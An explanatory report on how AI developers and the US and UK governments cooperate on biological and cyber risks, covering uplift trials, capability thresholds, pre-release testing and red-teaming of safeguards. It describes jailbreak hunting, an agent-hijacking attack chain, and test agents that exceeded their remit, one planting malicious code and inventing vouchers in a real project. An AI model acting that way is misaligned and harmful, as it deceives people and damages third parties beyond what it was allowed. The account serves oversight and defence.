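# AI companies and governments working together on biological threats and cyber defence: access, information sharing and public accountability

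## What AI companies and governments each bring to the work

Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI models have worked with governments, chiefly those of the United States and Britain, to guard against two dangers. The first is that a model helps someone produce and release a pathogen (a virus, bacterium or other agent that causes disease). The second is that a model finds and exploits a flaw in software that a bank, hospital or power company depends on. A person would usually be directing the model, but in 2026 several AI agents attacked real systems during tests without their operators intending it.

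AI companies and governments cooperate through several separate arrangements. Government scientists test models before their public release, and officials tell companies some of what they know about threats. Selected defenders get early access to models that can hack, and both sides try to ensure that the flaws those models find are repaired before criminals use them. Nearly all of this is voluntary, at least formally.

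### The terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so the models that qualify change every few months. Developers add safeguards, which are measures that stop or detect harmful use. For instance, they train the model to refuse certain requests and run a classifier, a separate program that screens conversations and blocks those it scores as dangerous. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to give help its safeguards should block. Some jailbreaks work on only one narrow kind of question, while universal jailbreaks work on almost any. Some people look for jailbreaks as a regular job. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) opens with four government experts in London trying to get bioweapon instructions from a chatbot that had at first refused.

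Safeguards are hard to build because much of the knowledge involved is dual-use. The same facts serve a vaccine laboratory and a weapon-maker, so a dangerous question may not look dangerous. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a test of how models handle such questions, which the evaluation company Scale AI built with the US government's testing centre. Scale tested about 30 frontier models on 600 realistic chemistry questions of ambiguous purpose. The models got roughly half the answers right, and the best got two-thirds. When a model identified a question as dual-use, it usually answered anyway. Scale's researchers had expected more refusals where the risk was high and the benefit low, but they found no such relation.

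How worrying a correct answer is depends on its uplift, which is how much more a person can achieve with a model's help than with other available means. FedScoop defines uplift more loosely, as help beyond what the person already knows, which would include anything a library could supply.

Governments classify information when they judge that disclosing it would damage national security. Only people whom the government has vetted, and who need the information for their work, may see it. Most employees of AI companies don't have this clearance. This is a particular problem in biology, because governments often keep secret the facts that developers would need to work out which dual-use questions to worry about.

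### The institutions and what each can do

The main American developers are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI. Because they hold the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, only they can give a tester a version with the safeguards off, retrain the model, or cut off a customer. They also hold the logs of what people ask. In 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit industry body through which rival developers share information about threats and work out common safety practices. The Forum has no public authority over its members.

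In the United States, the main government contact for AI companies is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reports that President Trump ordered agencies in September 2026 to write "superintelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", and that the office is now officially CAISSI. Most of the agreements and reports about its work predate the change and use the older abbreviation.

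CAISI has no power to compel anyone. Its tasks, as listed in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, include making voluntary agreements with developers, running unclassified evaluations of risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the office had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on models still unreleased. CAISI has to borrow expertise because its budget is small. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts its allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. CAISI draws on other agencies through the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security).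 NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding participants, among them the Energy Department and the National Institutes of Health. More than ten agencies now take part.

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is part of the Cabinet Office, according to its page on the British government's website. News Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that it has £360 million in government backing, and The News International's *World's first AI-powered lab aims to prevent future pandemics* (2026) reports a further £120 million in October 2026. The money pays for specialists whom a standards office rarely employs. A recruitment notice from the institute describes a chemical and biological team in which virologists and bacteriologists work beside software engineers and behavioural scientists. When Anthropic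 held back its Mythos model in April 2026 because of fears about its hacking abilities, UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States to get the model for safety testing. It published findings six days after the announcement.

The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and helps protect the government's most sensitive systems. Under Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), its director also decides which AI models count as covered frontier models, meaning those whose hacking ability passes a classified threshold. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, defends civilian federal networks. It can issue binding directives to the agencies that run them, while it offers hospitals and utilities advice and services.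 Under the same order, CISA and the NSA help the Treasury form a clearinghouse that collects reports of vulnerabilities (software flaws that attackers can exploit), checks and ranks them, and coordinates their repair.

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the American nuclear stockpile for the Department of Energy, is relevant to work on biological threats and cyber defence because of how it handles secrets. Its scientists know which facts about weapon design must stay secret, so they can judge a model's answers when a company's uncleared staff could not lawfully learn whether those answers were right. Biology poses the same problem, but it is much less clear which facts must stay secret.

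### The case for cooperation

AI companies that run their models on computers they control have records of how people use them. A government that wants to know what an unreleased model can do has to ask its developer. Developers have been fairly forthcoming. NIST reports that they frequently supply CAISI with models whose safeguards they have reduced or removed, which helps because testers learn little about what a model knows when it refuses to answer. But anyone can download an open-weight model, such as the Chinese company Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which CAISI assessed in 2026, and its maker cannot see what people do with their copies.

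Governments hold secret knowledge of threats and the legal power to act. An intelligence service may know which groups have sought a weapon and where they got stuck, which a developer designing safeguards would also want to know. In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Hersman (2026), a former director of the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, writes that this understanding is "locked behind highly classified walls" and calls for a permanent centre for sharing it. The US government used its legal power on June 12, 2026, when it made Anthropic take down both Mythos and Fable 5, a more heavily safeguarded form of Mythos, over a jailbreak that the company called narrow.

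Having both knowledge and the power to act does not guarantee that the knowledge will inform decisions. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI seems to have tested the model days before the takedown, but that its evaluations had little influence on the decision.

Companies and governments hold different information, so supposedly neither can judge the danger alone. A company can learn that its model outperforms 94% of expert virologists, the figure Hersman cites from a 2025 benchmark, and still not know whether anyone who wants a weapon lacks what the model supplies. The benchmark measures knowledge, as Hersman concedes, and a weapon takes more than that. Officials may know exactly what a would-be attacker lacks but never have seen the model. A sceptic can reply that much of this assessment needs no secret information, since outside researchers built the benchmark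 without any.

So companies need to share models and usage data, and governments need to share their knowledge of threats. DualChem is a small example. Scale had the capacity to build high-quality tests, while the government had expertise across the range of risks and chose to start with chemistry. They kept the questions private so that no model could have seen them in training. Scale sells evaluations, so its enthusiasm for repeating the exercise "across any domains" deserves some caution, but the two did divide the work according to what each could contribute.

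If a company shows its model to an agency and the agency keeps its standard secret, everyone else must take their word for the result. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* raises this problem about the NSA's classified threshold, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects more broadly to accepting high-stakes AI outputs on "institutional faith". The argument for cooperation doesn't solve this problem. Even if all its premises are true, it shows only that information has to move between companies and governments, not whether that sharing should be voluntary or how much of it should be private.

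### Why biology and cyber differ

AI companies and governments can exchange information much more easily about cyber attacks than about biological ones. Hersman points out that cyber attacks happen constantly and in fairly predictable ways, so the path from a model's capability to its misuse is clear. Organisations for pooling reports already exist, at least for unclassified material. Biological attacks are rare, so people designing safeguards have few cases to learn from, and the most useful facts are secret.

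Hersman slightly overstates the gap in writing that biology has no established mechanisms for government and industry to share information. CAISI's agreements with developers support information-sharing and testing in classified settings, and health officials sit on the TRAINS Taskforce. But those arrangements exist to examine models, and they fall short of a standing channel through which a developer could learn what an attacker is after, or an official could learn what a suspicious customer has been asking.

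Testing also differs between cyber and biological threats. Evaluators can test a model's hacking ability directly by having it try to break into a practice network. For biological weapons, they have to measure substitutes, such as exam scores or harmless laboratory tasks, because they can't let a volunteer finish a weapon to find out whether the model helped. Researchers disagree about what these substitutes imply.

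Cyber tests can themselves become attacks, however. In August 2026 UK AISI disclosed that agents in one of its cyber evaluations had acted against real people. The agents had internet access to mimic a real attacker's tools. UK AISI paused its riskiest evaluations, tightened the agents' internet access, added real-time monitoring and reworked how it designs the tests. By the start of October it could resume most of the work, according to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

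Cyber and biological threats differ most in what defenders can do after something has gone wrong. A software maker can patch a vulnerability, and a model that finds the flaw is as useful to the maker as to an attacker, which is why defenders are given a head start. There is no patch for a released pathogen, and the nearest substitutes are early detection and quickly developed vaccines and treatments. Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab aims to speed up both, with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) lists the companies' share as computing, model credits, technical support and trusted access, which means access to a more capable or less restricted model than the public gets.

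A patch protects only the machines that get it, and the operators that Executive Order 14409 singles out for help, including rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, are unlikely to be the quickest to install one. Still, a developer can learn from a cyber failure and repair much of what it exposed, whereas decisions about biological safeguards have to be made earlier and with less evidence.

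### Chronology, 2023 to late 2026

- July 2023: Leading AI companies make voluntary commitments to the Biden administration on safety, security and transparency.
- October 2023: President Biden signs the executive order that, as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* recounts, established the US AI Safety Institute.
- November 2023: Britain hosts the first AI Safety Summit and launches its own institute, which the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* presents as the next step after its Frontier AI Taskforce.
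- August 2024: Anthropic and OpenAI sign testing agreements with the US institute.
- February 2025: The British body swaps "Safety" for "Security" in its name, a change that Ilott and Leung, in *Our First Year*, date to the 14th.
- June 2025: Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-establishes the US institute as CAISI.
- April 2026: Anthropic withholds Mythos from the public and gives selected defenders access.
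- May 5, 2026: CAISI announces testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.
- June 2, 2026: President Trump signs Executive Order 14409.
- June 12, 2026: The US government forces Mythos and Fable 5 offline; Anthropic restores access on June 30.
- August 3, 2026: The White House has finalized voluntary tests of hacking ability, reports Rozen (2026), in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*; the framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).
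- September 29, 2026: Trump and the leaders of six technology companies sign a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside audits, as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report.
- October 12, 2026: Three senior CAISI officials are to move to the White House, according to a report relayed in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).
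- October 24, 2026: Britain announces the AI Biosecurity Lab.

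## Biological uplift and how it is measured

Researchers measure uplift by comparing the success rates of two similar groups. One group tries a task with a model's help, and the other tries it with the best help available without the model. Uplift is the first group's success rate minus the second's. If 30% succeed with the model and 20% succeed with a search engine and a library, the uplift is 10 percentage points. Researchers often report the ratio instead, which here is 1.5.

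Measured uplift depends heavily on what counts as the best alternative to the model. The internet is an obvious choice, but it now includes rival models, some of which anyone can download. A new model may add almost nothing to what last year's model offers, even if the two together add a good deal to what people could do before either existed. A developer that compared each release only with the one before could truthfully report little uplift every time. OpenAI avoided this in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, by using the tools available in 2021 as a fixed baseline.

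Uplift is how much a model helps a person. It differs from what the model knows, because the person may be unable to use a correct answer, and from what the model can do alone. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test in which Sequitur Research measured how much of a simulated laboratory workflow OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out alone, using harmless organisms as stand-ins. Such a test doesn't measure uplift, because the model isn't helping anyone. Still, if a model could do the whole job, its user's lack of skill would matter much less.

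For an attack to happen, someone must want to carry it out, have the skill, get the materials and equipment, and escape notice for long enough. Uplift tests measure skill and little else, so they cannot establish the risk of an attack on their own. One point of uplift could matter a great deal if many people were trying to build a weapon, but even ten points would produce no attacks among people who would never want one. Intelligence services know more about intent, but they have no standing channel for sharing this with developers.

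### From exam questions to the laboratory

The cheapest test is a set of questions. The best known in this field is the Virology Capabilities Test, published by Götting and colleagues in April 2025. Its 322 questions, many with images, cover practical problems in virology, such as why an experiment has gone wrong. Each question lists several statements, and a candidate must pick out all the true ones to score, so guessing rarely works. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to suit their specialities. OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the experts on the questions each had answered.

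Scores have kept rising. Anthropic reports 58% in the system card (the document a developer publishes about a model's tests and safeguards) for Claude Mythos 5.1. The company treats a score as notable if it reaches the experts' average. Its recent models all score well above that average, so reaching it is no longer very informative.

In expert red-teaming, specialists spend hours trying to get dangerous help out of a model and then rate what they got. Anthropic's uplift scale runs from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (insights that only a world-leading expert could give). The biologists who tried Mythos 5.1 gave it a median of 2, which means it saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemists found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it a 0. With a spread this wide, the rating depends a good deal on the rater. It also measures usefulness rather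 than uplift as defined above, because there is no comparison group.

Written planning tasks require a complete plan, which other experts then grade. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic and a firm called Frontier Design Group paired five biologists with specialists in using language models. Two of the biologists specialised in plant disease, and three were general microbiologists. Each team had 16 hours to devise a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. The teams with plant-disease specialists scored slightly higher overall, but graders could not reliably tell their plans from the others, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. That suggests the model made up for much of the missing expertise. But no team worked without the model, and no team had to carry out its plan.

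The most realistic test is a controlled laboratory trial in which volunteers attempt harmless stand-in tasks with or without a model. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2024), a nuclear weapons laboratory that also does biological research, announced such a trial with OpenAI in July 2024. The trial would measure how much GPT-4o helped experts carry out and troubleshoot a safe, standard procedure. The team's earlier work had found that GPT-4 gave mild uplift, but it had tested only written tasks.

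It is unclear what came of the plan. In 2025 Romero-Severson and colleagues at Los Alamos published a small pilot in which employees with no laboratory experience used either an AI reasoning model or the internet alone. The participants and kind of model differ from those in the 2024 announcement, so this may be a separate study. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), which reports a trial with 153 participants, lists the Los Alamos pilot among the few earlier hands-on studies. Those studies were short, had ten participants or fewer, or both.

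### The trial with 153 novices

The research organisation Active Site ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Most participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Active Site randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and frontier models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers turned off. The other 76 had internet access with AI tools blocked.

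Each participant worked alone on five harmless tasks that together model how a laboratory builds a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory and a goal for each task but no instructions, and they had to choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The main measure was whether people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with access to models did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The uplift was therefore −1.4 percentage points, a difference of one person, which is too small to show that the models helped or hindered.

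The models looked better on other measures. On the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference. People with models also finished this task about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues split the work into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the group with models got that far.

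Pooling all the tasks gives an estimate that a model makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers added this analysis after completion rates turned out too low for the planned analysis to be informative, so the estimate deserves less weight, but it is probably still the best single number available for models of that generation.

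The Frontier Model Forum helped pay for the trial and had one representative on its advisory board. A finding of little uplift suits the Forum's member developers. But it is hard to see how anyone could have steered the result, because the researchers had registered their main measure in advance, an independent statistician did the randomising, and the funders had no authority over the design.

### What "no significant difference" can hide

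An invented example shows the problem with small numbers. Two groups of 76 people each attempt a task. About four people (5%) succeed without a model, and about eight (10%) succeed with one. The model seems to have doubled the success rate, an uplift of 5 percentage points.

To see how far chance could have moved that figure, a statistician computes the standard error of the difference:

√(0.05 × 0.95 / 76 + 0.10 × 0.90 / 76) ≈ 0.043, or 4.3 points

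The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from about −3 to +13 percentage points. Because the interval includes zero, the researchers would have to report no significant difference. But they also could not rule out that the success rate had doubled, or that it had risen by 13 points, which would more than triple it.

Statistical power is the probability that a trial will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. If the true rates were 5% and 10%, a trial of this size would detect the difference only about one time in five. The researchers would need roughly 430 people in each group to detect it four times in five.

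The real trial also had limited power to detect an effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, a difference that 150 people would have been enough to detect. The tasks proved far harder than expected. At the success rate seen in the internet group, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Its main result is compatible with models cutting the success rate to a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6.

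The trial is evidence against the claim that mid-2025 chatbots had a huge effect, such as turning novices into competent virologists, but it does not prove that they gave no help. Subject experts and skilled forecasters had predicted that 27% of the participants with access to models would finish the core tasks, and about 5% did.

### How a model can beat virologists and barely help novices

The benchmark and trial results are consistent because they measure different things. In the benchmark, an expert has already noticed the problem, chosen the relevant details, supplied any picture and phrased the question in technical language, so the model only has to answer. A novice at a laboratory bench has to do the expert's preparation as well, then judge whether the answer is any good and carry it out by hand.

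The trial's records show that 40% of the people with models never uploaded an image, so the models had no pictures of the work on their benches. Heavier use didn't predict success at growing cells. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, presumably because watching someone handle cells teaches more than reading about it.

The trial is weaker evidence than it may seem that the need for hands-on skill protects the public, whatever the models know. Growing cells was the task thought to require a mentor, yet more than half of the internet group managed it without one. Models did worse on a task that required choosing the right DNA fragments and materials, often giving wrong answers. People with models placed their first orders sooner but were no more likely to order the right things. This was a failure of knowledge and reasoning, which newer models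 could well fix.

Every model in the trial is now out of date. Participants started with models such as o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, and got GPT-5 only for the last two weeks or so. Anthropic reports that the newer Mythos 5.1 matched the best of 57 skilled human candidates on a test of designing and predicting biological sequences. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

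More recent evidence comes from planning exercises with Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's November model. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's results. Graders estimated that people would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the teams' reports without the model, compared with 8.4 days for reports produced with the earlier Opus 5.5. Most participants (13 of 16 in one scenario and 14 of 16 in the other) thought the task impossible in 16 hours without Mythos 5.2. However, no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

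Participants' opinions about whether models help them are weak evidence. In the novice trial, people without models became more convinced over the weeks that a model would have helped them, while those with models became less convinced that theirs did. Another trial like that of Hong and colleagues, with 2026 models and several times as many people, would provide better evidence than any number of planning exercises.

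### Where companies draw the line

Developers use thresholds to turn this evidence into decisions, and the main distinction is between known and new weapons. Anthropic calls its thresholds CB-1 and CB-2, for chemical and biological. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a known type of weapon and use it to catastrophic effect. It reaches CB-2, which covers novel weapons, if it can replace scarce expertise, so that a well-resourced team could do without one of the few world-leading specialists it would otherwise have to recruit. OpenAI's 2025 framework drew a similar line between helping novices create known threats (High) and helping experts create new ones (Critical).

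Anthropic handles doubt differently at its two thresholds. For CB-1, it admits that nobody can say with full confidence whether a model qualifies, and it treats its most capable models as if they do. Its safeguards for these models are real-time classifiers, controls on who may be exempted from them, rewards for people who report jailbreaks, and protection against theft of the weights. The company took the same approach with Claude Opus 4. According to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (2025), it added the safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had crossed an earlier version of the threshold.

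A model stays below the CB-2 threshold as long as Anthropic can identify weaknesses that disqualify it. The company found that Mythos 5.1 rarely had new ideas, reassured users about real obstacles, sometimes misreported the conclusions of published studies, and presented guesses as estimates. These are serious faults in a potential replacement for a top scientist. But the model had passed at least one of Anthropic's preset marks on each of the two automated CB-2 tests. Anthropic considers those tests necessary but not sufficient, so the verdict rested mainly on the judgment of a small number of experts.

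Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, applies the same reasoning. The company treats the model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities, because it differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and shared several of the weaknesses that kept that model below CB-2. In November Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2 either, and Mowshowitz agrees. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations doing biomedical research can apply to use Mythos 5.2, while the public gets the more heavily safeguarded Fable 5.2.

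Each of these judgments relies on the one before it, and the first was uncertain. When Anthropic placed the original Mythos 5 below CB-2, it called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and said that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly uplift well-resourced attackers. Mythos 5.1 was a modest improvement on Mythos 5, and Mythos 5.2 was a modest improvement on Mythos 5.1. Successive modest improvements can take a borderline model over a threshold even if none of them seems large enough to do so alone.

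The threshold has also changed. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a database that tracks companies' policies, says the threshold used to concern assisting moderately resourced teams with expert backing. The newer wording requires the model to replace a world-leading specialist. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, but its *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists an "updated threshold" for novel weapons among the changes to its policy. Replacing a world-leading specialist sounds harder than assisting a competent team. Given what Anthropic wrote about Mythos 5, it might have reached a different conclusion under the old wording.

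### Who should decide, and whether anyone would see a jump coming

At present the developer sets the threshold, chooses the tests, runs most of them and announces the result. This is practical because the developer has the model first and knows better than anyone how to get the most out of it. But the developer also faces delayed releases and restricted sales if the model crosses the threshold.

SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science helped to develop Anthropic's virology tests, and Dyno Therapeutics grades the sequence-design test, but none of them decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. CAISI and UK AISI could contribute secret knowledge of threats to that decision.

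METR's (2026) evaluation of Opus 5.5 shows how limited an outside check can be. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, worked unpaid and had ten business days of access for its capability tests. The evaluation covered AI research rather than biology, and METR did not aim to verify compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed off on it.

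It would be better if developers kept running the tests but someone with no stake in the release judged the unredacted results against a standard set beforehand. Setting the standard beforehand may matter more than who applies it. Mowshowitz complains that the numbers go up with each model and Anthropic then decides whether they are high enough, without having said what number would be. The standard could be a level of expert rating instead of a test score, as long as the company commits to it before seeing the results. This could answer the objections that developers would train their models to stay just under any published number, or that the number would miss what an experienced biologist notices.

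Even an impartial judge could miss a sudden jump in capability. Mowshowitz doubts, with good reason, that Anthropic's method would catch one in advance. Models have already passed the thresholds on many of the quick automated tests, and laboratory trials are slow. Hong and colleagues finished theirs in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026, by which time the models they had tested were no longer the best available.

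A jump might also come after release, if someone found a better way to use a model that had already passed. Anthropic reports that better prompting and software tools partly fix the failings it found in Mythos 5.1, though the shortage of new ideas persisted despite sustained effort. It also suspects those failings were worse in the version its red-teamers used, which had its safeguards removed, than in the released model, and says this modestly lowers its confidence in the result.

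If the tests can't be relied on to give warning, safeguards have to be in place before there is evidence that they are needed. Anthropic has partly done this by restricting some kinds of biology research help on Mythos 5 and its successors, even though it judges these models to be below CB-2. Trials could also give earlier warning if researchers tracked how far participants get as well as whether they finish. When only one novice in twenty completes the work, a model could help many more get most of the way with hardly any change in the completion rate.

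## Government testing of models before release

CAISI and UK AISI both do pre-deployment testing, in which outsiders examine a model before its public release. How much they can find out depends largely on the access the developer gives them, which can range from an ordinary customer's account to a copy of the model's weights.

### Degrees of access

| Form of access | What a tester can find | What it exposes the company to |
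|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use of the released product | Weaknesses that any customer could find | Very little, since the public has the same access |
| Early use | The same weaknesses, while there is still time to fix them before release | Leaks about an unannounced product, and pressure to delay it |
| A version with reduced safeguards | What the model knows and can do when nothing blocks it | Theft of a more dangerous model, and accidents during testing |
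| Prototype safeguards and internal policies | Where the defences are thin, and exactly which requests the company wants to block | A guide for attackers if the documents leak |
| Monitoring data | How close each attempted jailbreak came to escaping detection | A much faster way to perfect an attack, if the data leak |
| Weights | How the model works internally, and how it behaves after retraining | Permanent loss of control, since nobody can recall a copy |

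A company can grant a government different kinds of access in almost any combination. It might let the government use a model before release without providing any documents, or supply monitoring data for a product that is already on sale.

Ordinary use reveals little about what information a model can provide, because its safeguards make it refuse some requests. Testers can avoid this by using a "helpful-only" version, from which the developer has removed the usual refusals. They can also use this version to grade jailbreaks, by comparing its answers with those of the jailbroken model.

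Helpful-only versions are also the most likely to cause an accident. The UK AISI agents that acted against real people in 2026 were running under what the institute's *Incident Report* calls "deliberately permissive conditions", with some safety filters off. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* reports that this happened in 10 of the 122 runs of one challenge on July 28. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) attributes 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5. In one case, an agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented people to vouch for it. A human rejected the code, and investigators found no real-world harm. Still, a company that hands over an unprotected model takes on the risk of the tester's mistakes. Anthropic paused some external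 cyber evaluations after the incident.

Access to monitoring data mainly saves testers time. An attacker learns only whether an attempt worked, but a tester who can see the classifier's score also learns whether the latest change to the attack brought it closer to working.

Testers who have a model's weights can retrain it to see whether its safeguards still work, and can question it without the developer seeing what they ask. CAISI could do this with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 because anyone can download the model. NIST (2026) warns that people who run an open-weight model on their own computers can get around its safeguards, even if it resists jailbreaks well. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic lists weights among the things it gave the two agencies in 2025.

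### The agreements with CAISI

In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum of understanding with what was then the US AI Safety Institute. Under the terms described in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would get access to major new models before and after their public release, and would do joint research with the companies on measuring and reducing risks. It also planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements. The two institutes published joint pre-deployment evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that November and of OpenAI's o1 in December.

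CAISI has since renegotiated these agreements. A spokesperson told Axios in May 2026 that the partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic are "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs". NIST attributes the renegotiation to the commerce secretary's directives and President Trump's AI Action Plan, but doesn't say which clauses changed.

Like the 2024 agreements, those that CAISI announced on May 5, 2026 with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI cover tests before release, tests afterwards and shared research. The 2024 announcement focused on safety risks and safety improvements, while the 2026 one focuses on national security, "voluntary product improvements" and the state of international AI competition. Testers could use the same biology questions under either set of agreements, but the 2026 focus gives CAISI another reason to test models, which is to tell the government how far ahead American models are.

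The 2026 agreements also support testing in classified environments. This matters most for biology, where a question based on secret intelligence may itself be secret, in which case a tester can't send it to a company's ordinary servers. NIST hasn't explained whether companies install their models on government computers for these tests. It says CAISI's mandate is to lead unclassified evaluations and to coordinate with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the intelligence agencies. Those departments and agencies presumably do most of the classified work.

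These agencies take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, which CAISI convenes. Evaluators from across government can join the tests, and taskforce members regularly give feedback. NIST does not describe the taskforce as having the power to approve or delay a release.

NIST's count of more than 40 completed evaluations is hard to interpret because it seems to include tests done after release, and NIST doesn't break it down by developer or by risk. Forty quick runs of a standard question set would be less useful than three or four studies like those described below.

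The public knows these agreements through press releases, which omit most of the terms that determine how much a test can find. They don't specify a minimum testing time, which forms of access a company must grant, or which models count as "major". They also leave unclear whether CAISI may publish a result that the developer dislikes.

After the government forced its newest models offline in June 2026, Anthropic committed in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) to giving designated US government partners expanded early access to models and their safeguards. It also committed to assigning technical staff to work alongside the evaluators and providing computing power for their tests. The early access applies to models that "materially advance the capability frontier" in areas relevant to national security. Anthropic doesn't say who decides which models qualify. If the company decides, it could withhold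 a model from early testing by judging the advance too small.

### The joint testing of 2025

The best-documented government testing is the work that CAISI and UK AISI did with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025. Both companies published accounts of it on September 12 that year. The agencies mostly left the details to the companies, with NIST and UK AISI both referring readers to the companies' posts, so the fullest evidence comes from the firms whose products were tested.

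OpenAI's work with UK AISI on safeguards against biological misuse began in May 2025 and covered GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company gave the testers prototypes of its safeguards, helpful-only models and its internal policy on biological misuse. It also let them read the reasoning of the AI monitors that screen conversations. It switched off some protections so that the testers could probe one component at a time, and disabled the system that bans suspicious accounts.

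UK AISI's testers looked for universal jailbreaks. Whenever they found a weakness, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards and the testers tried again. The two teams met about once a week until August, by which time both products were out. UK AISI produced more than a dozen detailed reports, some about the monitors and others about settings that let harmful material enter or leave the product unscreened. In response, OpenAI changed the product, corrected how it enforced its policies and retrained parts of its classifiers. It also began testing its monitors against the jailbreaks UK AISI had found.

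According to OpenAI, UK AISI believes the safeguards became substantially stronger. Near the end, the testers could apparently still find universal jailbreaks, but only with sophisticated techniques and after triggering many warnings. OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before they got that far. This is an improvement, but it depends on OpenAI noticing and acting on the warnings, as well as blocking the dangerous answer. However, the testers had inside information and accounts that OpenAI could not ban, so some of the failures would have been much harder for an outsider to find.

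CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent aimed to protect the agent's users. Early access helped the team understand how the system was built, and it later tested the released version. It found two previously unknown vulnerabilities that at first looked useless to an attacker because of OpenAI's other protections. CAISI then combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents, and the resulting attack worked about half the time. Under certain conditions, it could have let an attacker control the computers the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of the report. CAISI seems to have found the vulnerabilities after release, in which case testing that ended at launch would have missed them.

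Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar work on its Constitutional Classifiers, the programs that screen conversations with Claude. Both agencies tested several versions before the release of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and continued testing afterwards. Anthropic supplied models ranging from unprotected to fully protected, so that testers could develop an attack on an easy target and then adapt it to harder ones. It also gave them design documents, a record of known vulnerabilities, its detailed lists of prohibited requests, and direct access to the classifiers' scores.

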